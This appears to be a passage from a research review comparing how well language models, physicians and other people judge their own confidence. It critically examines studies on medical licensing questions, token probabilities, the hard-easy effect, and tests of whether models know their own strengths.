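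The same small model averaged 78% confidence on these cases, where its accuracy was 94%, and 80% confidence on MetaMedQA, where its accuracy was 56%. The prompts and questions differed, but this resembles the internists' confidence ratings of 7.2 and 6.4. For both the model and the internists, average confidence was a poor guide to how difficult the test was.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

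Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, reported how confident 12 models were in their right and wrong answers. They took 655 licensing questions in five specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, making 1,965 in total. The models had to divide 100% confidence among four options. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

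| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 67.4% | 70.5% | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 64.4% | +5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 53.6% | 59.5% | +5.9 |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 87.2% | +1.7 |
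| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 58.6% | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 81.6% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.4% | −2.0 |

The more accurate models tended to state lower confidence, which brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were slightly underconfident. But every model was at most 6 points more confident when right than when wrong, and Qwen2-7B was significantly more confident when wrong. The contrast was clearest for Qwen2-72B, whose average confidence almost equaled its accuracy, but whose confidence in a single answer gave a user very little information about whether that answer was right.

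All twelve models are now out of date. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested later models, which developers have also since replaced. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical examination questions. Each model answered first and then rated its answer in a separate prompt.

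| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Sum, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 93.8 |

Accuracy only loosely predicted calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 100, as they would for a model that claimed to be certain of nearly every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o differed by only 3 points in accuracy, but GPT-4o's calibration error was twice as large. Claude's lead over GPT-5 in calibration is far too small to matter, given how much both models varied between specialties.

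Even the lowest of these calibration errors is not evidence that the model knew when it was likely to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across specialties. If it had given every answer the same confidence, 88.6%, its average calibration error would have been about 0.04, lower than the 0.06 it got by varying its confidence. The prompt may have added some noise, because it asked models to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant certain.

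Boie and colleagues also found that average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was highest for skin and lowest for social and preventive medicine, so fairly constant confidence across specialties could explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a stated confidence of 95% is less reliable on a question about vaccination policy than on one about a rash.

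### Token probabilities as a better signal

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared two measures of confidence on the same answers. Nine models answered 2,522 US medical licensing questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer letter. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether its answer was right or wrong.

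| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above token cutoff | Right below token cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

Token probabilities were clearly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones for all nine models. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. The published rates imply that about 72% of its answers fell above the token-probability cutoff, and 98% of those were right. The best cutoff on its stated confidence kept only about 62% of the answers, of which 95% were right. The researchers chose each cutoff on the same questions they used to evaluate it, which makes these figures somewhat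 optimistic, but this bias could not produce such large differences in AUROC.

More accurate models also had better discrimination (AUROC) on both measures, and larger models were better calibrated. The discrimination result is stronger evidence of a link between accuracy and self-knowledge than a lower calibration error would be, because AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers. However, the models' stated confidence was barely better than a constant forecast. GPT-4o's had a Brier score of 0.10, the same as if it had stated 89% every time.

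The models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and token probabilities, the better signal, have become harder for users to obtain. Machcha and colleagues note that OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models, though a hospital that runs an open model can still read them. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open models were strongly overconfident and that rescaling their probabilities with a single temperature parameter removed most of their calibration error. But answering only when confidence was high helped substantially only for the most accurate model, as one would expect if rescaling corrected the confidence levels without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

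### Questions built to defeat habitual reasoning

Medical licensing questions often follow familiar patterns, so a model's confidence may look more reliable on them than it would be with an unusual patient. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which the usual pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one question, the patient takes an anticoagulant, a familiar cue for bleeding in the brain, but the question also establishes that the patient has no brain. Other questions offer a plausible treatment when the right choice is to seek more information.

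Five physicians scored 66% on average. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to 10 days, and used agreement between the answers as a measure of the model's confidence. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones, but even the best were overconfident.

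The improvement with size is hard to interpret because the team measured it partly with Brier scores, which also reflect accuracy. The questions were designed to make models fail, so the results don't show how often a model is overconfident in ordinary practice. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still shows why treating agreement among a model's answers as confidence is risky, since a familiar pattern can lead a model to make the same mistake in all 15 attempts.

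Passing doubtful questions to a physician would not always have helped either. Most of the five physicians answered incorrectly on the same 20 of the 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of its 15 attempts on 9 of those 20, and wrong in at least 11 on another 8.

### An examination that allows blanks

The Spanish residency examination, the MIR, gives physicians a reason to judge their own answers. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank earns 0. In this report's terms, the error penalty is one third, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%.

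Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, scored four open models on 1,552 questions from eight of these examinations. For each examination, they used a model's record on the other seven to estimate how often its answers with a given token confidence were right, and left a question blank if that estimate was below 25%. They did not tell the models about the penalty.

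Gemma-3-27B scored a net 67.7 points per 100 questions, which implies that it answered about 76% correctly. In the 2023 competition it would have ranked around 1,628th, high enough to choose from 43 of the 45 specialties. Leaving questions blank never raised any model's score, because even the least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether the models know when they are likely to be wrong, because with this penalty for wrong answers, leaving a question blank helps only when the model would do worse than a random guess.

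MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with further medical training, was less overconfident than the original model and so better calibrated, but it was also less accurate, at about 74%. Its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The models were also no less confident in correct answers when some of their reasoning was clinically unsound. In a separate test, they had to explain why they rejected each wrong option, and another language model compared their reasons with physicians' commentaries. Between 13% and 38% of correct answers included at least one clinically unsound reason.

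### What a fair comparison needs

We can't tell from these studies whether physicians or models judge their own answers better. The internists in Meyer and colleagues' study wrote their own diagnoses and rated their confidence out of 10, while most of the models chose a lettered option and gave their confidence as a percentage. Kim and colleagues gave physicians and models the same questions but reported confidence only for the models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used questions that candidates had answered under the same penalty, but only the candidates knew about it.

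A fair test would give models and physicians the same new cases, ranging from routine to very hard. Experts would first check that each case contained enough information for a diagnosis. Without that check, a cautious answer might reflect missing information in the case instead of a gap in knowledge.

Models and physicians would then need to rate their confidence on the same scale, with an explicit meaning for each rating. The dermatology study of students and specialists used ratings from 33% to 100%, which can be compared directly with accuracy. A rating of 7 out of 10 or a tick beside "confident" can be compared this way only if everyone understands it as the same probability.

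Deferral is harder to match between physicians and models. A physician who is unsure can order a test or call a colleague, and the internal medicine residents wanted some extra resource in 63% of cases. Most models in these studies had to answer from the text they received. Both groups should be able to defer for the same stated penalty. When they defer, they should still record their best guess, as the *I-CALM* prompt required of models.

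The penalty for an error also has to be high enough that deferring sometimes improves the score. Under the Spanish examination's penalty, Gemma-3-27B scored highest by answering every question. If each error cancelled three right answers, answering everything would earn it only about 3 points per 100 questions, and its score would depend almost entirely on how well it could identify the quarter of its answers that were wrong.

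## Experts outside medicine and direct comparisons of people with models

Most people are poorly calibrated, though they are the obvious standard for judging the calibration of models. Psychologists usually test calibration with two-choice questions, such as whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The participant picks an answer and gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it is right. On moderately difficult questions, answers given at 90% confidence are typically right only 75% of the time, according to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*.

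People do even worse when they have to give a range. If someone gives a range they are 98% sure contains the population of Brazil, and does the same for many other quantities, about 2% of the true values should fall outside their ranges. In *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed such experiments and found that 20% to 50% did. They found overconfidence in most other tasks too.

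They also warn that a few badly chosen questions can make people look overconfident. Many people confidently give the wrong answer when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and a test of such questions would make almost anyone look badly calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem, because its makers kept questions that models had answered incorrectly.

### The hard-easy effect

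Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on general-knowledge questions when they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does, so it doesn't require people to think too highly of themselves. Suppose a woman is 75% confident when she gets 75% of answers right, and her confidence changes by only half a point for each point of change in accuracy. On a hard test where she gets 55% right, her average confidence is 65%, so she is overconfident by 10 points. On an easy test where she gets 95% right, it is 85%, so she is underconfident by 10 points.

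The confidence scale adds to the effect. Nobody can state less than 50% on a two-choice question, so if a person who is guessing varies her confidence at all, her average will be too high. Someone who gets everything right can err only by stating too little confidence.

Similarly, most models were heavily overconfident on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, while Fable 5 was underconfident on Sánchez's easy chart quiz. So when a model is more overconfident than a group of people, the reason may simply be that the questions were harder for it.

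### Feedback and expertise

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. As early as 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to each forecast to show how certain it was. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that forecasters, who typically had several years' experience of giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. Much of the later evidence comes from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. (Murphy also worked out the three-part split of the Brier score, with repeated forecasts such as rain in mind.)

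The usual explanation is feedback. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain learns within a day whether it rained, and after a year she has hundreds of similar forecasts to check. If it rained on only half of the days when she announced a 70% chance, she can see that her numbers are too high. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters as groups that show little or no overconfidence, and notes that all three get regular feedback.

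Political experts rarely get quick, clear feedback on their forecasts. A forecast may take years to come true or fail, and the forecaster can often argue that a failed one was nearly right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists did little better than well-informed people forecasting outside their own field. Tetlock found that how the experts reasoned mattered more than their credentials. Those who drew on many ideas were better calibrated than those who relied on one big theory.

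Expertise alone therefore doesn't seem to make people well calibrated, and the physicians whose confidence barely fell on very hard cases support this. But comparing professions can't prove that feedback causes good calibration. Weather forecasters get feedback, but they also answer the same kind of question every day, and nobody picks the questions to be tricky. Lichtenstein and colleagues said it was unclear whether training, experience, special instructions or the quantities being estimated explained forecasters' good results with ranges, such as a range for tomorrow's high temperature.

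In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people could learn to give better probabilities, even in a shortened course of three sessions. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so a forecaster who is well calibrated about rain may be no better than anyone else at judging her knowledge of history.

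Feedback may improve only people's calibration. The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites an experiment in which feedback reduced bias in people's confidence but didn't improve their discrimination. Temperature scaling has the same limit in models. But the evidence on people isn't settled. In an earlier preprint, Steyvers and Peters cited a 2019 study as showing that training can improve both calibration and discrimination.

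### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. The 992 people were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The chatbots were the free versions available at the time, which newer models have since replaced.

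In the first two studies, participants predicted future events and estimated how many predictions they would get right. Each week for ten weeks, about 50 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of that week's American football games. People got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. The chatbots' figures are imprecise because each chatbot made only one attempt per week. In the second study, 106 people predicted nine Oscar winners. They averaged 3.65 right and estimated 4.29. Over 15 attempts, Gemini averaged 6.13 right and its estimates also averaged 6.13, although its estimate for a single attempt was typically off by 0.8.

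In the other three studies, participants estimated their total score both before and after the task. In a game based on Pictionary, they had to name 20 quick sketches. In the trivia study, they had to say whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. In the last study, the questions were about grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed university, and nobody could look up the data. Each model did the sketch task 30 times and the other two tasks 100 times.

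| Task | Participant | Average right | Expected before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| 22 trivia questions | 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
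| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| 30 university questions | 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Both people and models were overconfident more often than not. Cash and colleagues compared them by averaging the absolute gap between each participant's estimated and actual scores. They call this average calibration error, but it concerns total scores, so it isn't comparable with expected calibration error. In 24 comparisons between a model and people, the model's average gap was smaller 13 times, about the same 4 times and larger 7 times. The two Claude models always had smaller average gaps than people.

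Before the trivia task, people's estimates were off by 3.5 questions on average and ChatGPT's by 3.4, but the errors followed different patterns. ChatGPT usually guessed too high, while some people guessed too high and others too low, so people's average estimate was almost right. Subtracting three from every estimate would make ChatGPT's much better but people's worse on average.

The significance tests also count 100 conversations with one chatbot as 100 separate people. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that a model tends to repeat itself, so its attempts aren't independent. ChatGPT's estimates after the trivia task had a standard deviation of 0.66 questions, compared with 3.78 for people. A hundred attempts show fairly precisely how ChatGPT handles these 22 questions, but are much weaker evidence of how it would handle others.

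### Do people and models learn from doing the task?

Participants got feedback only on a few practice items, before their first estimate, and never saw their results on the main task. The second estimate therefore tests whether they could tell from doing the task how well they had done.

Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from such experience and models largely don't. The strongest support comes from the sketch task, where people's average gap fell from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini named fewer than one sketch in 20 correctly, yet afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

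The results of the other two studies are less clear. On the university questions, people's average gap fell from 4.84 to 4.28, which was not quite statistically significant. On trivia, people did not improve. They became so pessimistic that they estimated 9.7 right answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 expected from tossing a coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved significantly in both of the studies that included it.

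These results also fit a simpler explanation, because lowering an estimate helps anyone who started too high, whether or not they noticed their mistakes. People and Haiku lowered their estimates after every task, and the other models raised theirs, some only slightly. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question in each study, which brought it closer to its score on trivia, where it had started too low, and further from its score on the university questions, where it had started almost right. People may have learned how they were doing, or they may just feel less sure of themselves after a hard task. Cash and colleagues could separate these explanations by checking whether the people who did worst lowered their estimates most.

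Other research also suggests that models adjust their confidence poorly. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes debates between models in which confidence rose as the debate went on and both sides could be highly confident of winning. It also cites a finding that leading models predict their success at tasks better than chance, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with the task.

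Training can improve confidence estimates in both people and models. Steyvers and Peters report that it can improve both calibration and discrimination in models, and that the gains carry over to some new subjects and question types. But training a model to rate its confidence in a single answer didn't help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants also improved mainly on tasks similar to the one they had practised.

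### Separating self-knowledge from accuracy

Steyvers and Peters conclude that people and models are similarly overconfident and can have similar discrimination. They base this comparison on the five studies by Cash and colleagues, so it doesn't independently support those studies' findings. They also caution, as their preprint did not, that AUROC partly depends on task performance and that Cash and colleagues did not control for this.

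The share of right answers doesn't by itself affect AUROC, but a person who knows more also has better evidence for judging each answer. Someone who knows nothing about baseball can't tell which of her guesses about home runs are right, even if she is generally good at judging her own certainty. Comparing her AUROC with a baseball writer's mostly measures the difference in their knowledge of baseball.

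Psychologists deal with this using two quantities from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and meta-d′. In this theory, each two-choice question gives a person a noisy impression of which option is right. d′ measures how well these impressions separate the two options. It is the distance between the average impression when one option is right and the average when the other is right, in standard deviations of the noise. For someone with no preference for either option, a d′ of 0 means 50% accuracy, a d′ of 1 means 69% and a d′ of 2 means 84%.

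An ideal judge would base her confidence on the same impression as her answer and be more confident when that impression was stronger. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed noise, her AUROC would be 0.50 at a d′ of 0, 0.66 at a d′ of 1 and 0.80 at a d′ of 2. Her AUROC rises because she knows more, since she judges her own answers as well as possible at every d′.

Meta-d′ works backwards from a real person's confidence. It is the d′ that an ideal judge would need for her confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as this person's does. Both quantities are on the same scale, so psychologists can divide one by the other:

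M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers. Suppose someone gets 84% right, a d′ of 2, but their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1. Their ratio is 0.5, so their confidence leaves out some of the information behind their answers. A ratio above 1 means that their confidence reflects information that their answers did not, for example because they noticed a slip after choosing.

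Under a rough version of this correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better knowledge could explain its whole AUROC advantage over people on the trivia questions. Sonnet got 73% right and had an AUROC of 0.65, while people got 52% right and had an AUROC of 0.50. Ideal judges with the same accuracies would have AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.52. This calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard, which they weren't. It also can't explain Gemini's result, since Gemini had an AUROC of 0.62 despite getting only 45% right, which is worse than chance.

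On the university questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 64% right and people got about 52% right, but both had an AUROC of only 0.52. The model's confidence was therefore no better than people's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The sketches allow the fairest comparison, because people and ChatGPT both named about 62% of them correctly. People had an AUROC of 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each participant and averaged the results, people scored significantly higher than ChatGPT (0.83 versus 0.77).

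That second method matters because pooling answers can put people at a disadvantage. One person may give a doubtful answer 60% confidence and another 85%, so pooling mixes their scales even if each ranks her own answers well. Repeated attempts by one model are likely to use a similar scale. With pooled answers, models had higher AUROCs than people in 6 of 14 comparisons and lower ones in none. With separate calculations, models had higher AUROCs in 4 comparisons and lower ones in 4, so they had no overall advantage, though these figures are less precise because each rests on at most 30 answers.

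Liu and colleagues mention football predictions as a task on which models can have better discrimination than people, though they warn that such experiments are small. The evidence for this example is weak. Bard's pooled AUROC was 0.60 and people's was 0.52, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and both averaged 0.62 when AUROC was calculated separately rather than pooled.

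Researchers have begun to apply the same correction to models. Liu and colleagues describe one method, Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, which turns multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones and calculates a ratio much like the M-ratio. They describe models' ability to judge their own answers as generally weak to moderate across studies of this kind. The approach is harder to use on open questions, and the results depend on how researchers ask for confidence. The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, so it would have been a poor measure of self-judgment for the people in the trivia study, who were almost guessing.

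### Comparisons with experts

Cash and colleagues did not use experts in any of their five studies. They acknowledge that they compared average people with some of the best available models, and suggest that specialists in a subject would make a fairer comparison.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), neuroscientists and several models judged which of two versions of a research abstract contained the real result. The experts and every model were right more often when they were more confident. The researchers describe this as good calibration, but in this report's terms it is discrimination.

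The study also measured confidence differently in the two groups. The experts rated their own confidence, while the researchers measured each model's confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, which reflects how much better the model predicted one text than the other. They then ranked these differences, so the models gave no probabilities that could be checked for calibration. The models were also more accurate than the experts, which makes it harder to compare how well each group judged its own answers.

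People often call models expert-level because of their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but those scores compare models with experts on accuracy. Researchers would have to compare the confidence of a model and a chemist on the same questions to find out whether the model notices its mistakes as well as the chemist does.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were significantly less overconfident on GPQA and MMLU when researchers first asked them how confident they were about the questions, then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The models' confidence also varied with difficulty more like people's does. Matching people is a modest standard, though, because people's confidence doesn't fall far enough on hard questions.

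## Whether a model's confidence is about itself or about the question

A model's confidence can appear to reflect its own limits when it reflects only how hard a question is for everyone. Someone watching a quiz show can guess that most contestants will know the capital of France and few will know the capital of Burkina Faso, without knowing anything about them. Confidence based on general difficulty can be well calibrated and can separate right answers from wrong ones without containing any information about what this particular model can answer.

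Some tests of self-knowledge cannot distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from its understanding of the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) criticises the SelfAware question set for using questions that nobody could answer, since recognising them requires only reading comprehension. It also argues that earlier work overestimated how well models' internal states reveal made-up answers, because features of the question alone often predict which answers will be wrong.

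Suppose models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 40 easy questions right and the same 40 hard ones wrong. Of the other 20, A gets only the 10 about Portuguese history right, and B only the 10 about Polish history. Both models give 100% confidence on the easy questions, 0% on the hard ones and 50% on the history questions. Each is then perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.98, even though the two models give the same confidence on every question.

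On the 20 history questions, each model's AUROC is 0.50, meaning its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. If the models knew their own strengths, A would be more confident about Portuguese history and B about Polish history. To test for self-knowledge, researchers therefore need questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

### Two models with different training

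Anthropic researchers ran this comparison in 2022 using P(IK), a trained estimate of whether a model will answer a question correctly. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. Model A had been trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, while model B had been trained on one pass through it, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict whether it would answer TriviaQA questions correctly.

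The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same test questions, but A alone was right on 650 and B alone on 826. The table gives the average P(IK) on those questions.

| | Only A was right | Only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions that only it got right, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because both models would then have given higher scores to the same set of questions. But the effect is small, and each model's average P(IK) was below 50% even on the questions that only it got right.

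In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained both models to predict A's successes, and then both to predict B's. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863, but B predicted its own successes better than A did, at 0.872 against 0.846. One possible explanation is that B was the better predictor in general by about 0.013 and that each model also had an advantage of about 0.013 on its own successes. The two effects would cancel out on A's successes and add up on B's. Each model's advantage on its own successes would again be a sign of some self-knowledge, but very little.

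### Can outsiders predict a model's success as well?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated this kind of test with larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each of the two would get right. When the models were given the answers as well as the questions, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, which the team attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself when given only the questions. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

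Those two percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Another result from the same paper is more convincing. The team trained one small predictor on the records of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained only on the record of the model they had to predict. Other models' records would help in this way if mostly the same questions are difficult for different models.

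Shared difficulty could also hide real self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Where the models agree in this way, one can predict the other's success by predicting its own. The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would answer a question correctly, and compared them with probes that made the same prediction from another model's activations on that question. The models were versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

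Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On questions where two models disagreed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts, in all nine combinations of model and question set, but none for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues think facts and mathematics differ because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

The test probably exaggerates the size of that advantage. A probe trained on B's activations partly learns to detect when B will succeed, and on questions where the models disagree, B succeeds exactly when A fails. But this can distort the probe's predictions only if B's activations contain information specific to B. The objection therefore casts doubt on the 5% figure more than on the existence of such information.

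A model may also contain this information without being able to report it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some evidence that models can report things about themselves. A model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its later behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. However, the study is about behaviour, and a model could explain its choices well without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

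### Yes-or-no judgments from 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (May 2026) put questions from six benchmarks to 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before attempting a question, each model had to say yes or no when asked if it could answer it. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD, with its reading passages removed), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), law (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode).

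Moran and Whiting first asked how many different difficulty rankings lay behind the models' answers. Two models could rank the questions identically by how hard they look but say yes up to different cutoffs. If one said yes to 80 of 100 questions and the other to 50 of those 80, the ordinary correlation between their answers would be only 0.5. The researchers therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the rankings behind the yes-or-no answers and would be 1 here.

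Factor analysis then finds the smallest number of underlying rankings that can account for these correlations. On SQuAD, one ranking accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, so the models tended to be less confident on the same questions. For MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, it took three or four rankings to account for the correlations. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

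The models' agreement about difficulty is useful only if they are right. On SQuAD, success also followed one main ranking, which accounted for about 68% of the variation in which answers were correct. The table shows how closely the main confidence ranking matched this one, first on all questions and then excluding questions that nearly all or nearly none of the models answered correctly or said yes to.

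| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, disputed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Moran and Whiting conclude that confidence matches performance mainly on questions that are trivial or impossible for everyone. But removing extreme cases lowers most correlations, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Height, for example, predicts basketball performance much better in the whole population than among professional players. If removing the trivial and impossible questions cut the spread of confidence on SQuAD to a third, that alone would reduce a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.23. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but this doesn't affect the low correlations calculated on all questions, such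 as 0.04 in law. The correlation barely changed in one case, from 0.36 to 0.34, when models had solved a MATH problem with full information and then judged whether they could have solved it with less.

### The pairwise test and the exception in mathematics

Comparing rankings shows whether the models' shared estimate of difficulty is accurate, but not whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability. Moran and Whiting therefore compared models in pairs, testing whether a model that predicts it can answer a question is more likely to succeed than one that predicts it can't. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in success and 1 if they match perfectly. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

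Even these small values could arise without self-knowledge. A strong model may succeed on easy and medium questions, and a weak one only on easy questions. If the strong model also says yes more often, the two will differ in both confidence and success on the medium questions, even though their answers reflect only the shared ranking and a rough estimate of their own overall accuracy. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship between differences in confidence and differences in success disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

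The signal on MATH came almost entirely from pairs in which one model was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step, and the other was not. In many of these cases, the reasoning model had solved the problem while judging whether it could. Moran and Whiting set this result aside because they define self-knowledge as judging an ability without using it. The distinction may not matter to a user, since confidence based on an attempt is still about this model and this question, but it matters when a system checks confidence first to save the computation an attempt would take.

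In a further test on one or two models per benchmark, the researchers asked for each judgment 20 times and used the share of yes answers as confidence. The average judgment of all 20 models predicted a model's success better than its own judgment in every case but one, which was a near tie. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.74 for the group's average and 0.63 for GPT-4o's own judgment. But averaging over 20 models reduces individual errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had some information about itself that the others lacked.

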